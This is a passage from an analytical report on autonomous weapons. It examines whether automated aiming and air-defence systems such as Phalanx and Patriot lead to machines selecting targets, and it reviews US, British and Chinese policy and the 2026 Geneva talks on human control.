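The dates in these forecasts were also too early. Adams reported that a US Senate committee wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles within 15. US forces met neither goal. Singer cites a 2005 report in which the US Joint Forces Command suggested that autonomous robots would be the norm on the battlefield within 20 years. By 2025 Ukraine was using self-steering drones on a large scale, but there is no good evidence that most of them chose their own targets.

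### Has air defence made weak control seem normal?

Adams thought technology would push people aside. Bode and Watts argue that habit also plays a part, because decades of using automated air defences have made it seem appropriate for people to have little control. They call this a norm, meaning an understanding of what is appropriate that guides behaviour. In their account, the norm grew out of practice as armed forces bought these weapons and gave operators less to do, without any government announcing it.

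To support this, Bode and Watts compiled a catalogue of 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are close-in weapons like Phalanx, eleven defend a wider area, and six defend against ballistic missiles. They wanted to cover all three types, the leading developers of autonomous weapons, and the period from the 1970s to the present. They deliberately included Phalanx and Iron Dome, which campaigners had described as acceptable, and three systems that had shot down airliners.

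Bode and Watts used public sources to describe the history, upgrades and automatic functions of each system. They also recorded two rough indicators of how much the machine does: how many targets it can track and engage at once, and how long it takes in automatic mode from detecting a target to engaging it. Several close-in weapons, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds. Russia's S-400, which has a much longer range, reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can properly consider an attack in six seconds.

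Response time is a poor measure of human control, although the doubt about automatic mode is reasonable. In the airfield example from the start of the report, the computer labelled an object after six seconds, which left an operator in the loop 22 seconds to decide. If the computer had taken 16 seconds, the operator would have had only 12. A faster computer can therefore give the operator more time, as long as it still has to wait for approval.

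Bode and Watts also acknowledge that much of their information comes from manufacturers, who may exaggerate. They say they can't tell how often crews use automatic mode, because armed forces keep their rules for using weapons secret. They call their entries indicative, not definite. Their detailed study of five shootdowns helps to explain how control fails, but it can't show how often this happens or whether it has become more common.

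The best evidence for the norm is how even critics of autonomous weapons treated air defence. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to "function within the bounds of meaningful human control". But its reasons were that these systems operate within tight limits, attack munitions and not people, and let a person override them, so it may simply have judged the systems on their merits.

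A norm of accepting weak control would be easier to detect where automation isn't necessary. If armed forces accept weak control only against fast missiles, the missiles' speed is enough to explain it. Habit becomes a more likely explanation if they also accept it against slow targets that a crew has minutes to examine. The catalogue doesn't show which explanation is right because almost all of its systems are meant to stop fast attacks.

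### Has "in the loop" changed its meaning?

The gradual-shift argument combines three claims: the meaning of "in the loop" changes, people defer more to machines, and machines gain authority to select targets. Any of these could be true without the others. An army could relabel a weapon without altering it. An operator could approve everything a machine proposes while remaining free to refuse. A navy could let a gun fire by itself even though its sailors distrust it.

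Writers use the phrase "in the loop" in different ways. In 1944 a gunner was in the loop because he helped correct the aim, but today the phrase refers to the decision to attack. Current definitions also conflict. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, considers a person in the loop if AI data is used to select targets with a human in command. On Bode and Watts's scale, a person is on the loop if a program selects the target and waits for approval. A gunner who approves a target selected by software could therefore be in the loop by one definition and on the loop by the other.

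Bode and Watts aren't consistent either, since elsewhere they describe an operator in the loop as someone who must approve the release of a weapon. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), Bode also describes the person who authorises an attack as being in the loop.

These differences don't prove that officials stretched the phrase "in the loop" to hide a growing role for machines, and Singer's evidence for that claim is weak. He says the people in the loop in the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns had only a veto. But the Vincennes's crew had to press several buttons before Aegis would fire, which gave them much more than a veto. His description better fits the Patriot shootdown of an F/A-18 in 2003, because Patriot fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

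A British statement gives him better support. In 2014 a member of the House of Lords, answering for the government, said that a human assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons in British operations. He said that humans also found the targets, except with the Phalanx gun, which still needed a human's authorisation to fire. Phalanx needs that authorisation in its manual mode but not in its automatic one, so its design did not guarantee the human control he described. His statement may still have been an accurate account of how British crews used the gun.

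A stronger argument, from Bode and Watts, is that when only seconds remain, approving an attack becomes much like vetoing one, because the operator can do little more than accept or refuse the machine's choice. Bode warns that such an operator may be "ornamental". The two kinds of control still differ when the operator doesn't respond, because only the on-the-loop weapon then fires.

### Do people defer more than they used to?

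Experiments show that people often follow a machine's bad advice, but Singer's argument depends on people deferring more as machines prove reliable. This is plausible, since people catch fewer of an aid's mistakes when it is consistently accurate.

The clearest example outside the laboratory is the US Army's use of Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War. Confidence in the system led the Army to use automatic mode more and train crews less. Singer's argument predicts this, but the evidence covers only one system over 12 years, and after the losses of 2003 the Army began teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications.

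Singer's main example, the USS Vincennes, doesn't fit, because the crew believed a colleague's report over the correct altitude shown by the computer. Bode and Watts note that some writers use the case to illustrate "under-trust", the opposite fault.

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 is another difficult case for him. An Iranian crew shot the airliner down over Tehran in January 2020 with a Tor-M1 missile system, and Iran said the crew had mistaken it for a cruise missile. Investigators never publicly established which mode the system was in. Bode and Watts think it was probably manual, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that it would not have matched the computer's criteria. If they are right, the crew made a mistake that the computer would have avoided.

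People clearly defer to machines too much in some circumstances, but there are no measurements over several decades that would show whether they do so more than before.

### Have machines gained authority to select targets?

Machines have gained the authority to choose targets in air defence. In the early 1960s, the US Navy's computers only recommended which weapon to use against which target. By 1980, Phalanx could select a target and fire at it, and the Army used Patriot's automatic mode in 1991. Some drones can now look for a target after losing contact with their operators. Bode also cites reports that Ukrainian forces have used attack drones that strike without human approval in the last stage of flight, though these drones may only be following a target that someone had already marked.

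Authority over firing has moved in more than one direction. After Patriot destroyed two friendly jets in 2003, the US Air Force stopped letting Patriot crews decide when to fire. Upgrades can also help people identify targets. Radar alone can't distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, but Bode and Watts describe an infrared camera on the French Crotale system that, according to its maker, lets an operator do so.

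The weapons with the longest history of aiming assistance were not the first to choose their own targets. Bombsights still didn't choose targets decades after the Norden, and laser guidance even gave bomber crews more control. Bode and Watts write that gunners kept meaningful control when they used the US Navy's Mark 14 sight during the Second World War, although it automatically corrected for an aircraft's movement. They date the weakening of control to supersonic aircraft and more advanced missiles, so by their own account human control weakened because people had less time to react, not because they had help with aiming.

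### Can aiming stay separate from choosing?

Defenders of aiming aids can argue that choosing a target and aiming at it are different tasks. The shooter chooses a drone, and the sight calculates how to hit it. If the shot misses, the failure is obvious because the shooter had already chosen the target. A fire-and-forget missile also steers itself towards a target that a pilot has identified, and armed forces have used such missiles for decades without giving them general permission to attack.

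Homing can turn into choosing when the intended target isn't where the weapon searches. In 2003, a Patriot missile fired at a false track homed in on an F/A-18 that nobody had chosen, and a drone that loses its marked truck can attack the wrong one. A designer can reduce this danger by making the weapon abandon the attack when it loses its target, though this also ends some attacks that would have succeeded.

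Splitting the tasks may also affect how well the person does their part. Bode criticises the military habit of dividing work by listing what people do best and what machines do best. When a machine takes over one task, the person's remaining work changes, which can create new problems such as poor attention. A soldier who holds SMASH's trigger and waits for the shot has to keep the sight on the drone, and may pay less attention to whatever is behind it. This is a reason to test the soldier and the sight together, but it doesn't mean that the sight has chosen the target.

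### Better aim can increase a person's control

People also have more control over the result of an attack when the weapon goes where they intend. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a bridge, and one hit is enough. If each bomb has a 10 per cent chance of hitting, the crews need 22 bombs for a 90 per cent chance of success, and about 20 of them will miss. If each bomb has an 80 per cent chance, two bombs give a 96 per cent chance, and on average less than one misses. With the less accurate bombs, people still make every targeting decision, but most of the damage is to things they didn't choose to attack.

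This is the best argument for aiming aids, and it is hard to rebut when the person has chosen the right target. But when the target is wrong, the aid makes the mistake deadlier. If the building beside the bridge is a hospital and the commander has confused the two on a map, 20 of the 22 inaccurate bombs may miss the hospital, but the accurate ones will probably destroy it. Better aim therefore makes it more important that the person has good information and enough time to reconsider.

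Aiming assistance may also lead to more attacks. A commander who would not risk 22 bombs near houses might approve an attack with two, and then many more like it. The total harm could rise even as each attack became more precise. But that harm would still result from people's decisions, and machines would have gained no authority to select targets.

### Phalanx after 46 years

Phalanx has changed less than we would expect if machines steadily gained authority. It has been able to select its own targets since 1980. In 2026 it is still mainly a defensive gun that shoots at objects. Its operator can still override it, and crews can choose manual mode. The US Navy hasn't used it as a reason to let machines choose whom to attack on land.

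But its range of targets has widened. The current version can engage missiles, small boats and helicopters, and the boats and helicopters usually have people in them. According to Bode and Watts, Russia's state arms exporter, Rosoboronexport, advertises another close-in gun, the AK-630M-2, for use against "enemy manpower and firing points on the shore", although the advertisement doesn't establish that the gun would select people automatically.

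The larger change could also come through other weapons. Bode and Watts cite a description of close-in guns as the "first wave" of autonomous weapons and loitering munitions, such as the Israeli Harpy, as the second. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. If commanders accept the Harpy because they are used to Phalanx, Phalanx's own stability is weak evidence against the larger change.

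A simpler explanation, though, is that a drone out of contact with its operator has to find its target alone or not at all. Showing that Phalanx set a precedent would require evidence that the people who approved later weapons relied on it, such as records of their discussions. A chronological list of weapons isn't enough to show this.

### Heller's reply about real soldiers

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller, a professor of international law, questions whether a shift to machines would be bad. He argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and does exactly what he intends. Real soldiers, he says, are tired, frightened and biased. He expects autonomous weapons to comply with the laws of war better than people do if sensors and AI improve enough.

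The Vincennes incident supports his argument, because sailors under stress misreported accurate data. The downing of Flight 752 also supports it if the Iranian Tor was in manual mode. In fairness, critics who count a machine's errors should also count the human errors it would prevent.

The people who write a weapon's rules can also be hurried or biased, and their mistakes spread further. A frightened soldier may misjudge one aircraft, but Patriot's overly broad criteria for recognising a missile could cause any battery that used them to mistake an aircraft for a missile. Heller's claim that machines will do better is a forecast, and it may hold for missiles over open sea long before it holds for armed men in a crowd.

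Heller adds that an autonomous weapon doesn't decide anything, because it carries out rules that people gave it. The person who chose what kinds of people and objects it would attack is the one who decided to kill. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible, but choosing a kind of target differs from choosing a particular one. An officer who orders a drone to attack any tank of one model hasn't seen the tank it destroys, or any family sheltering beside it. By the Pentagon's definition, the officer has left the selection to the drone. In effect, Heller accepts that selection moves to machines and disputes only that this is wrong.

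Heller disagrees with Bode and Watts most about when human judgement should count. Bode and Watts want operators who understand how the system picks targets, know what is happening around them and can question the machine's choice during an attack. Heller thinks this is too much to expect of real people. He prefers "meaningful human certification", which focuses on whether people have good grounds to approve the weapon before they use it.

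Certification avoids relying on someone with six seconds to think, but it requires tests that resemble the war in which the weapon will be used. Even realistic tests can easily miss a rare fault, as the Defense Science Board's review of Patriot showed. An operator might catch the fault, but only with enough time and a source of information other than the machine.

Heller concedes that autonomous weapons could make war more likely, because democratic governments may find it easier to start a war if the weapons reduce casualties among soldiers and civilians. He considers this the most persuasive objection, but points out that it applies to most weapons developed in the past century. It also applies to accurate aiming aids, whether a person or a machine chooses the target.

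### What kind of slope is it?

Calling the shift from automatic aiming to automatic target selection a slippery slope can mean several things. As a claim that accepting the first logically requires accepting the second, it is false, because selection replaces a person's choice of target, which good aiming only carries out. Someone can consistently accept the Norden bombsight and reject a drone that hunts for people, even though some devices, such as a sight that draws boxes around possible targets, are hard to classify.

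Using aiming aids could make armed forces more likely to adopt machines that choose targets, either because the forces come to trust the aids or because converting them costs little, since new software may be enough. The aids may also have come first without leading to the machines that choose, since faster missiles, jamming and cheaper computers encouraged both.

The order of events can't separate these two explanations. The US Navy used gun directors for half a century before it adopted Phalanx, which fits a causal slope. But it wanted Phalanx because of missiles like those that sank the Eilat, and might have wanted it just as much without the directors. Other observations would be more useful:

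| What to look for | If using aids causes the shift | If outside pressures cause it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons with long use of aiming aids and enough time for people to decide | Machines start to select targets | People go on selecting | People still select targets for bombsights |
| Two forces facing the same threat, one with much more experience of aids | The experienced force adopts automatic selection sooner | Both adopt it at about the same time | No good comparison |
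| A machine that performs well while the threat stays the same | Commanders give it more authority | Its authority stays the same | The Army relied more on Patriot's automatic mode after 1991 |
| An outside pressure that disappears | Machines keep their authority | People take it back | Too early to tell with drones |

The bombsights count against the strong claim that aiming aids regularly lead to automatic target selection. Patriot is the best evidence for a weaker version of that claim. The Army first used Patriot's automatic mode because of ballistic missiles, but it cut crews' training because it was overconfident in the system. However, Patriot already classified and selected targets, so this case doesn't show that aiming aids have the same effect. Showing that would require an example of a force that trusted a machine to choose targets because it had aimed well.

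Drones steered through fibre-optic cables could be a better test, because nobody can jam them. If a force lets jammed drones find their own targets but keeps pilots in charge of the cable-guided ones, jamming explains the exception. If it lets both kinds choose targets, even when a pilot has a clear picture and time to look, that would be much stronger evidence of the slope Singer described.

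## Do governments require a person in the loop?

Governments generally don't require a person in the loop for every weapon. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and British policy for human involvement that suits the situation. China has proposed banning only a narrow class of weapons that nobody could stop after launch. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two more years developing rules, without deciding whether the rules will be legally binding.

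### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to approve each attack.

The Congressional Research Service explains that the "appropriate" level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgement doesn't require manual control. Broader human decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon can be enough. Suppose an officer at the invented airfield checks the flight schedule, expects an attack and switches the gun to automatic for an hour. Forty minutes later the gun fires at an object that nobody has looked at. The officer may still have exercised appropriate judgement, having considered the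 likely traffic before choosing automatic mode.

The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials. The Pentagon's under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The same group, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research, must approve it again before the armed forces can use it. They consider whether the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and whether it will stop or request instructions from its operator if it can't. They also consider its testing, its controls, the operators' training and a legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent.

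Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior review. Neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against attacks that arrive very quickly or in large numbers, as long as they target objects and not people. The 2023 version extended the exemption to supervised weapons that protect drones and uncrewed vessels. A frigate's Phalanx fits the exemption for ships even in automatic mode. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review.

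The directive therefore makes it harder to introduce weapons that attack without supervision, but doesn't ban them. A drone that searches for tanks far behind the front could pass the review. The United States has made a firmer promise about nuclear weapons. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said a human would stay in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

This review resembles the certification that Heller prefers to supervision during an attack. But the reviewers all belong to the department that wants the weapon, and commanders can later disregard sound advice, as the Army disregarded its own early warning against Patriot's automatic mode.

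### What officials promise

American officials sometimes promise more than the directive requires. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. But Phalanx and Patriot can both select and strike targets in automatic mode. The statement could still be accurate if the official didn't count those systems' older software as AI, or if the "critical" decision is the one to switch on automatic mode, but either reading makes the promise much weaker than it sounds.

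Some officers have publicly supported a smaller role for people. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who led the US command that defends North America, called for a move from humans "in" the loop to humans "on" the loop.

The Pentagon official was responding to questions about a revision of the US armed forces' joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. The Pentagon approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, and described it in an article that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions". It predicts a change to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

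The first change sounds like a move from in the loop to on the loop, but "actions" could mean several things, because targeting includes collecting information and assessing damage as well as attacking. Software initiates an action whether it sends a drone to photograph a building or launches a missile at the building. The mention of completely autonomous systems is clearer, although the chapter presents them as something the armed forces may need, not something they have decided to use.

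The doctrine also cautions against relying too much on AI without human oversight, acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas", and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it doesn't supply. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could prevent mistakes. Software could check a proposed target against public maps, for example, and prompt a person to look again if something seemed wrong, whereas most of the systems in the accidents needed a person to check them.

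Also in June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. While officials worked on this, Tan argued that the directive's definitions needed an update, not an overhaul. The deadline fell in September, but no new directive appears to have become public by early December. Until one does, the 2023 directive is the best guide to what the Pentagon requires.

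The Pentagon has moved faster to reorganise its drone programmes. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered programmes together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want it to begin operating by October 2027. The memo's deadlines concern a commander, careers in robotics and the powers the command will need from Congress. The command's approved mission is to rapidly build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces, so more weapons will go through whatever review the Pentagon keeps.

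Anthropic, an American company whose AI the Pentagon uses on its classified networks, has asked for a stricter rule. It fell out with the department by insisting that humans should make the final decision to use force. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon always kept a person in the loop, as its official said, it would have had to change little to meet this demand.

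### Why "in the loop" is a poor legal test

Jason DiNapoli, writing in 2026, and Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer and philosopher, object to using the loop as a legal test. One objection is that the same weapon can count as having a person in the loop or not, depending on where someone draws the loop.

Whether a pilot who fires a radar-guided missile is in the loop depends on how the loop is defined. A pilot might see an enemy jet on radar 40 kilometres away, decide to attack it and fire. The missile flies at about 1,000 metres per second, so it takes roughly 40 seconds to arrive. For the first 30 seconds it heads for the place where the pilot's radar expects the jet to be. It then switches on its own radar and homes in on what it finds. The pilot is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but not if it is the last 10 seconds, when the missile steers by its own radar and the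 pilot may have no way to stop it.

The Pentagon's definitions in effect tie the loop to target selection, which answers most of this objection. The pilot selected the jet, so the attack had a person in the loop however the missile steered. But this answer holds only if the missile hits the jet the pilot selected, and a missile can hit something else, as when Patriot destroyed an F/A-18 in 2003.

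A more serious objection is that the term sets no standard for the quality of a decision. Two officers who each approve an attack would both be in the loop, even if one spent two minutes checking the flight schedule and calling another ship, while the other had answered 60 requests in the past hour and pressed "approve" after one second.

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, would distinguish between them. It requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. The second officer may have taken no precautions. An attack can break all of these rules even with a person in the loop, and an unsupervised weapon could in principle comply with them, for example when attacking a warship on an empty sea.

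A rule that a person must approve each attack is easy to check. A recording can show whether someone approved the attack before the weapon fired, but not how carefully they considered it. Requiring approval can therefore serve as a minimum safeguard where there is time for it, but approval doesn't show that an attack was lawful.

### Is meaningful human control any clearer?

Campaigners prefer to ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British disarmament group Article 36 introduced to the debate in 2013. Definitions vary, but they usually require a weapon that behaves predictably, a person who understands the target and its surroundings, enough time for that person to intervene, and someone who is accountable for the result.

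Meaningful control is in some cases a stricter standard than having a person in the loop. The officer who checked the schedule had meaningful control, but the one who pressed the button after a second did not. In other cases the standard is more permissive and could accept a weapon that fires without approval. If the anti-aircraft guns on the English coast in 1944 had fired by themselves, people would still have controlled much of the result, because Hill had closed the airspace below a set height to friendly aircraft.

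One objection is that "meaningful" is as vague as "appropriate". It doesn't specify how many seconds an operator needs, or whether they must see the target or only a symbol on a screen, so an armed force could call almost any arrangement meaningful. Diplomats have had the same trouble with the similar phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports that they were still debating what it meant in September 2025, two years into their latest round of talks.

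Vagueness alone isn't a good reason to reject a legal standard. The law of war already relies on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", and commanders and courts have worked out what they mean by applying them to particular attacks. Doing the same for autonomous weapons would be harder, because outsiders often can't find out how much a person was involved in an attack.

A better solution is to add measurable limits, such as how long a weapon may search, over what area, and how many attacks it may make. Suppose a drone looks for military trucks in a region where one civilian truck that resembles them enters each 10 square kilometres every hour. If the drone searches 10 square kilometres for 15 minutes, it will come across one such civilian truck every four flights on average. If it searches 40 square kilometres for two hours, it will come across eight per flight. The tighter limits reduce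 the number of possible mistakes by a factor of 32, even though nobody supervises the drone in either case.

### British and Chinese policy

Britain's position is closer to the American one than its ministers' assurances suggest. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, safe, responsible* states that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2014 the government told the House of Lords that a human authorised every release of weapons. The 2022 policy doesn't guarantee this, because the involvement it requires can mean supervising the weapon as it works or setting its limits beforehand.

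China supports a ban in principle but defines the banned weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has to be lethal, carry out its whole task without human intervention, be impossible to stop once it starts, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that take it beyond what people expect. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but stay under human control.

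If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing that an armed force would want to buy. It would not cover Phalanx, because an operator can stop it and it doesn't learn. It also would not cover a drone that hunts for soldiers, as long as the drone had a working off switch. The proposal would allow China to support a ban while continuing to develop nearly any weapon.

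### What the experts in Geneva agreed

International talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a text that could become the basis of new rules. The group adopted the text on 4 September 2026.

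The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, shows how the experts approached human control. It covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counted if an operator had set the parameters of its targets beforehand. The draft prohibited using such a weapon if its effects could not be "anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to achieve it:

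- People should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly by itself, for example by learning during the attack.
- People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a way to destroy or disable itself.
- Operators should work under a responsible chain of command, with training and displays that they can understand.

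None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack. The draft did include a call for governments to reduce automation bias "as much as possible", and the experiments on supervisors offer some guidance on how. But the measures were mostly worded with "should", which is weaker than the wording of the prohibitions.

The adopted text is weaker. It affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but it no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes these changes and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on them.

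The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had also dropped a paragraph telling governments not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that can't comply with the law. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a meeting, records his reasons. Some delegations refused to accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that governments already had.

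The loss of predictability matters because a commander can't limit a weapon's effects without knowing roughly what it will do. A government that follows the law in good faith will therefore test for predictability anyway, but one that doesn't will find it easier to claim its testing was good enough.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked governments to keep these requirements and add two more. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also proposed that governments use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus can change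 its role. In the ICRC's example, a bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target during the trip, but after the soldiers get off, a weapon still searching for the bus would attack civilians.

### The review conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's five-yearly review conference would open negotiations based on the experts' text. Before it met on 16 November, campaigners asked for one year of talks on a binding agreement, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which credits Reuters.

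Early on 21 November, the conference settled on a compromise. The experts will develop an "instrument" during 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be a binding addition to the convention. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026), although the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately.

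The United States and Russia both argue that existing law is enough, as ThePrint reported in March from a Reuters interview with the chair. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Russia's position at a September meeting to prepare for the conference. Its delegate accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Under Russia's approach, a state could decide that setting a drone's search area before launch was enough control, and no other state could point to a rule it had broken.

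At the same meeting, Britain and China welcomed the experts' text and wanted the work to continue within the convention. Neither asked for a binding treaty in those remarks. Austria warned that another mandate limited to discussion would not settle the remaining disputes.

The argument that existing law is enough has some merit, because the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and a new treaty that merely repeated this would change little. But existing law doesn't specify how much testing a weapon needs, how long it may search for targets by itself or whether it may target people. The most useful proposals address these questions.

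Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that campaigners for a treaty had named the UN General Assembly as an alternative forum. In October, 163 states in one of the Assembly's committees supported a resolution calling for negotiations. The Assembly can act by majority vote, so no single government could block a treaty there. However, a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and the United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the ban on anti-personnel mines that governments negotiated outside the convention in 1997.

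### Would the wording cover Phalanx or aiming aids?

Phalanx would probably count as a lethal autonomous weapon under the experts' text. Before they adopted it, the chair put on record the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", not its purpose or main function, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. It therefore doesn't matter that Phalanx is defensive. Presumably it also doesn't matter if the crew has put the gun in manual mode, because it could still fire by itself in automatic mode. The Pentagon likewise classifies a weapon by its most autonomous mode.

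A government could object that Phalanx doesn't "identify" targets, because it measures speed and course but can't tell whose aircraft it is tracking. But that reading would perversely exempt a gun from the rules because it couldn't tell a friend from an enemy.

Even if the text covers Phalanx, it wouldn't ban the gun, because the crew can already limit what it fires at and stop it. Turkey also recorded its view that the text allows autonomous self-protection within limits a person has authorised and does not require constant direct human control. A navy could probably keep using automatic mode much as it does now.

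The ICRC's proposals would have more effect on Phalanx's newer uses, such as firing at boats. Phalanx could not fire automatically at a fishing boat that a militia has borrowed, because the boat, unlike a missile, is not military by nature. An operator could still approve the shot in manual mode, and would usually have time to do so if the boat were slow.

None of the proposals directly addresses friendly fire, because the rules on civilians don't protect a country's own fighter pilots. A Patriot battery that shot down another Tornado might not break any rule on choosing targets. The draft recommended better displays and training, partly to prevent "unintended engagements". These could help, but the draft didn't require them.

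Most aiming aids fall outside the definition because a person selects the target. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen, such as a particular formation. A weapon isn't exempt if people choose only a category and the weapon picks targets within it. The Pentagon makes the same distinction between a particular column of tanks and any tank of one model. The table applies these tests to the systems described earlier. Its classifications are inferences from the wording, since no government or court has ruled on them.

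| System | Needs senior review under the US directive? | Covered by the experts' definition? | Effect of the ICRC's two additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on a crewed ship | No, because of the exemption for supervised defence | Probably, in any mode | Could fire automatically at missiles, but not at boats that are civilian by nature |
| SMASH rifle sight | No | No, because the soldier selects the target | None |
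| ATLAS, if a crew member must accept each target | No | Probably not | None |
| Drone that can only follow a marked truck | No | No | None |
| Drone that searches a road for trucks | Yes | Yes | Could attack only trucks that are military by nature |
| Drone that searches for soldiers | Yes | Yes | Banned |

ATLAS is the hardest system to justify leaving out of the definition. If the gunner has two seconds to decide and accepts nearly every target the software proposes, the software has most of the influence over who dies, but the definition still treats the gunner as the one who selected the target.

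Drones are harder to classify because a software update can turn one that follows a marked truck into one that searches for trucks. After the update, the definition would cover the drone even if its pilot still marked every target, because the definition depends on what the drone can do. The December draft called for governments to review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. But each government would carry out its own review, and another country's inspectors could not tell from the camera and chip alone whether the drone could choose its own targets.
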